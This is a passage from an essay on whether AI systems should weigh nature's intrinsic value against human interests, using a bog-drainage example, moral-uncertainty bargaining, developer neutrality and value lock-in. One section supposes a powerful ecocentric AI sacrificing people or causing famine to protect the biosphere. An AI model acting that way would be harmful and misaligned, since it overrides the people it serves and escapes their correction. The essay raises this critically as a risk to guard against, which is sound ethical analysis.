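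Some philosophers, including William MacAskill, would rescale the theories so that each has the same overall spread between good and bad options. In a single choice between two options, this makes the stakes equal under each theory, so the 90 percent side wins and the council drains the bog. If the developer rescales over many choices, the result depends on which choices it includes.

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, starts from the simpler question of whether a being *might* matter. In an interview for Examining Ethics' *Jeff Sebo* (2025), he says that if there is a realistic chance it does, we should give it at least a little consideration. He thinks plants, fungi and microscopic organisms might qualify, and perhaps some groups, such as insect colonies. His approach would therefore give the moss some weight, but probably not the bog, since he describes environments as having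 instrumental value. His rule is a sensible reason not to set the weight at zero, but it isn't enough to decide whether "a little" consideration justifies moving 500 homes.

Critics of this kind of reasoning say that ethics isn't a set of facts people can bet on. Sebo replies that even someone who thinks ethics only expresses our deepest values can be unsure what those values will turn out to be.

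### Bargaining between theories

An alternative is to treat the disagreement between the theories as a negotiation. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord imagined a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credibility. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have studied a more exact version based on bargaining theory.

Imagine 100 identical bogs. One side gains equally from each bog that people build on, and the other gains equally from each bog that survives. Assume that both sides get nothing if they fail to agree. A standard solution is to maximise

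(bogs built on)^0.9 × (bogs protected)^0.1

where the powers are the credences. The answer is to build on 90 and protect 10. Replacing 50 with 200 makes no difference, because multiplying one side's gains by a constant doesn't change which division is best. If the bogs differ, both sides can do better than this. Ecocentrism can give up ordinary bogs to save the ones with unique mosses, especially those that people could most cheaply do without.

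For an AI that makes thousands of land decisions, this approach is more attractive than letting one number settle every case the same way. But the result depends on what happens if the sides fail to agree. The ecocentric side has no reason to give up any bogs if they would all stay as they are without a deal, and the other side has no reason to spare any if councils would build on them all. The developer therefore has to choose this default instead of an exchange rate, and that choice can be just as controversial.

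### Whether a developer can stay neutral

People disagree deeply about whether nature has standing, so it seems presumptuous for a few companies, whose models now advise people all over the world, to teach everyone ecocentrism. Governments also want to influence the values in AI models. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) describes a broad effort by the US federal government to dictate them, and argues that regulating the documents that set them raises First Amendment problems.

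Animal Ethics replies that no alignment is neutral, because someone always decides which harms count. An agent told to minimise a budget, with no instruction about the bog, will choose the bog. O'Neill and colleagues similarly warn that AI built in an economy that aims at endless growth may learn to pursue growth too. The neutrality argument also applies to Animal Ethics' own proposal, since a model that gives weight only to sentient beings is not neutral towards moss.

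This reply doesn't prove that developers should include nature in a model's values. Every model's values leave out many things that somebody holds sacred, and most of those omissions are reasonable. Omitting a value is a problem only if the value has fairly wide support or a good argument behind it. Belief in nature's intrinsic value has enough of both to be worth considering, given the surveys that record this belief and the laws that already reflect it.

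Neutrality is also much easier in conversation than in action. A chatbot can explain to a student why Rolston and Singer disagree without favouring either, but an agent that has to submit a site plan can't leave the question open. It can tell the council about the moss and ask what to do, but if the council has already told it not to ask, it will follow the default set by the AI's developer.

### Fixing values too early

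Animal Ethics worries that AI systems built only for human interests could entrench that bias for decades or even centuries, because machines can copy themselves and keep the same aims. Morris and Peng think that today's choices about training and testing will become lasting defaults. Both therefore argue for acting soon. But their own values could be entrenched in the same way. If ecocentrism is false, an infrastructure that enforced it for a century would demand large sacrifices from people for nothing.

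The documents are not yet very fixed, since Anthropic and OpenAI both rewrote theirs in 2026. The loss of the moss would be permanent, which favours some caution about extinction while people are still arguing. This argument isn't decisive, because delay can also do permanent harm to people, for example if years in damp housing ruin a child's lungs. But it does suggest that developers should start with a modest weight that they can revise, and set a date for reviewing it.

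### An AI that puts nature above people

Regan's charge of environmental fascism is more serious when the ecocentrist is a powerful AI. Korecki raises the possibility that an AI might kill people because they destroy the biosphere, and answers that humans are part of the biosphere, so harming them harms it. This is a weak safeguard, because an AI might still sacrifice some people to save the biosphere, as a surgeon removes an organ to save a patient.

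Some proposals carry a good deal of risk. Tan's bachelor's thesis, *Impartial artificial intelligence* (2023), builds on Ken Daley's argument that humanity should, if it can, create an AI that is impartial between all sentient beings, despite the danger to humans. Tan would extend the AI's concern to every component of an ecosystem. Rogers wants AI systems to reduce humanity's share of the land's plant growth towards 10 percent. Researchers put that share at about 25 percent in 2005, and much of it was food for people and livestock. A powerful AI that pursued only this target could cause a famine.

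Northen and Wang tried to prevent this by removing any text that presented human absence or deprivation as good. They also tested models with a scenario in which children would go hungry that night unless the model took the full quota from an ecologically costly source. All four trained models they list fed the children at every level of pressure, as did the original models. The test therefore shows that the training didn't create this particular problem, but not how a much more capable system would behave. Few real conflicts are also as easy as this one.

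The danger comes mainly from combining concern for nature with unlimited maximising. As with gut bacteria, even a tiny weight on each species could add up to more than all human interests. A developer can avoid this by capping nature's total weight, or by using it only to choose between options that the law and the AI's users allow. The AI would also have to rank human oversight above nature, as Claude's constitution does, so that it never deceived or coerced anyone to save a bog. Such an AI would argue for building on the industrial estate, but would help to build on the bog if the council insisted. Many ecocentrists will find that too weak, but most human planners with ecocentric views accept similar limits in their jobs.

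### When ecosystems and animals conflict

An AI that gave weight to both ecosystems and animals would sometimes have to choose between them. If wild animals suffer more than they enjoy life, as some sentientists think, concern for the bog's frogs could even be a reason to drain it. Animal Ethics' rule about avoidable harm doesn't settle the matter, because draining the bog would kill the frogs living there now but prevent the deaths of the tadpoles that would have hatched there later. Korecki, who regards predation and death as part of healthy cycles, would leave the bog alone.

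The conflict is more direct in conservation work, for example if an AI controls traps that kill introduced stoats to protect a rare bird. A sentientist could approve if the stoats caused the birds enough suffering, but not merely because the birds were rare. Laukkonen and colleagues think AI may eventually need an ethical framework for sharing the world with other animals and digital minds, and they mention the tension between economic growth and conserving ecosystems. They don't explain how to weigh a species against the animals that threaten it. Until someone does, a developer that gives weight to both could at least tell the AI to try fences and fertility control first, and to use traps that kill instantly where those fail.
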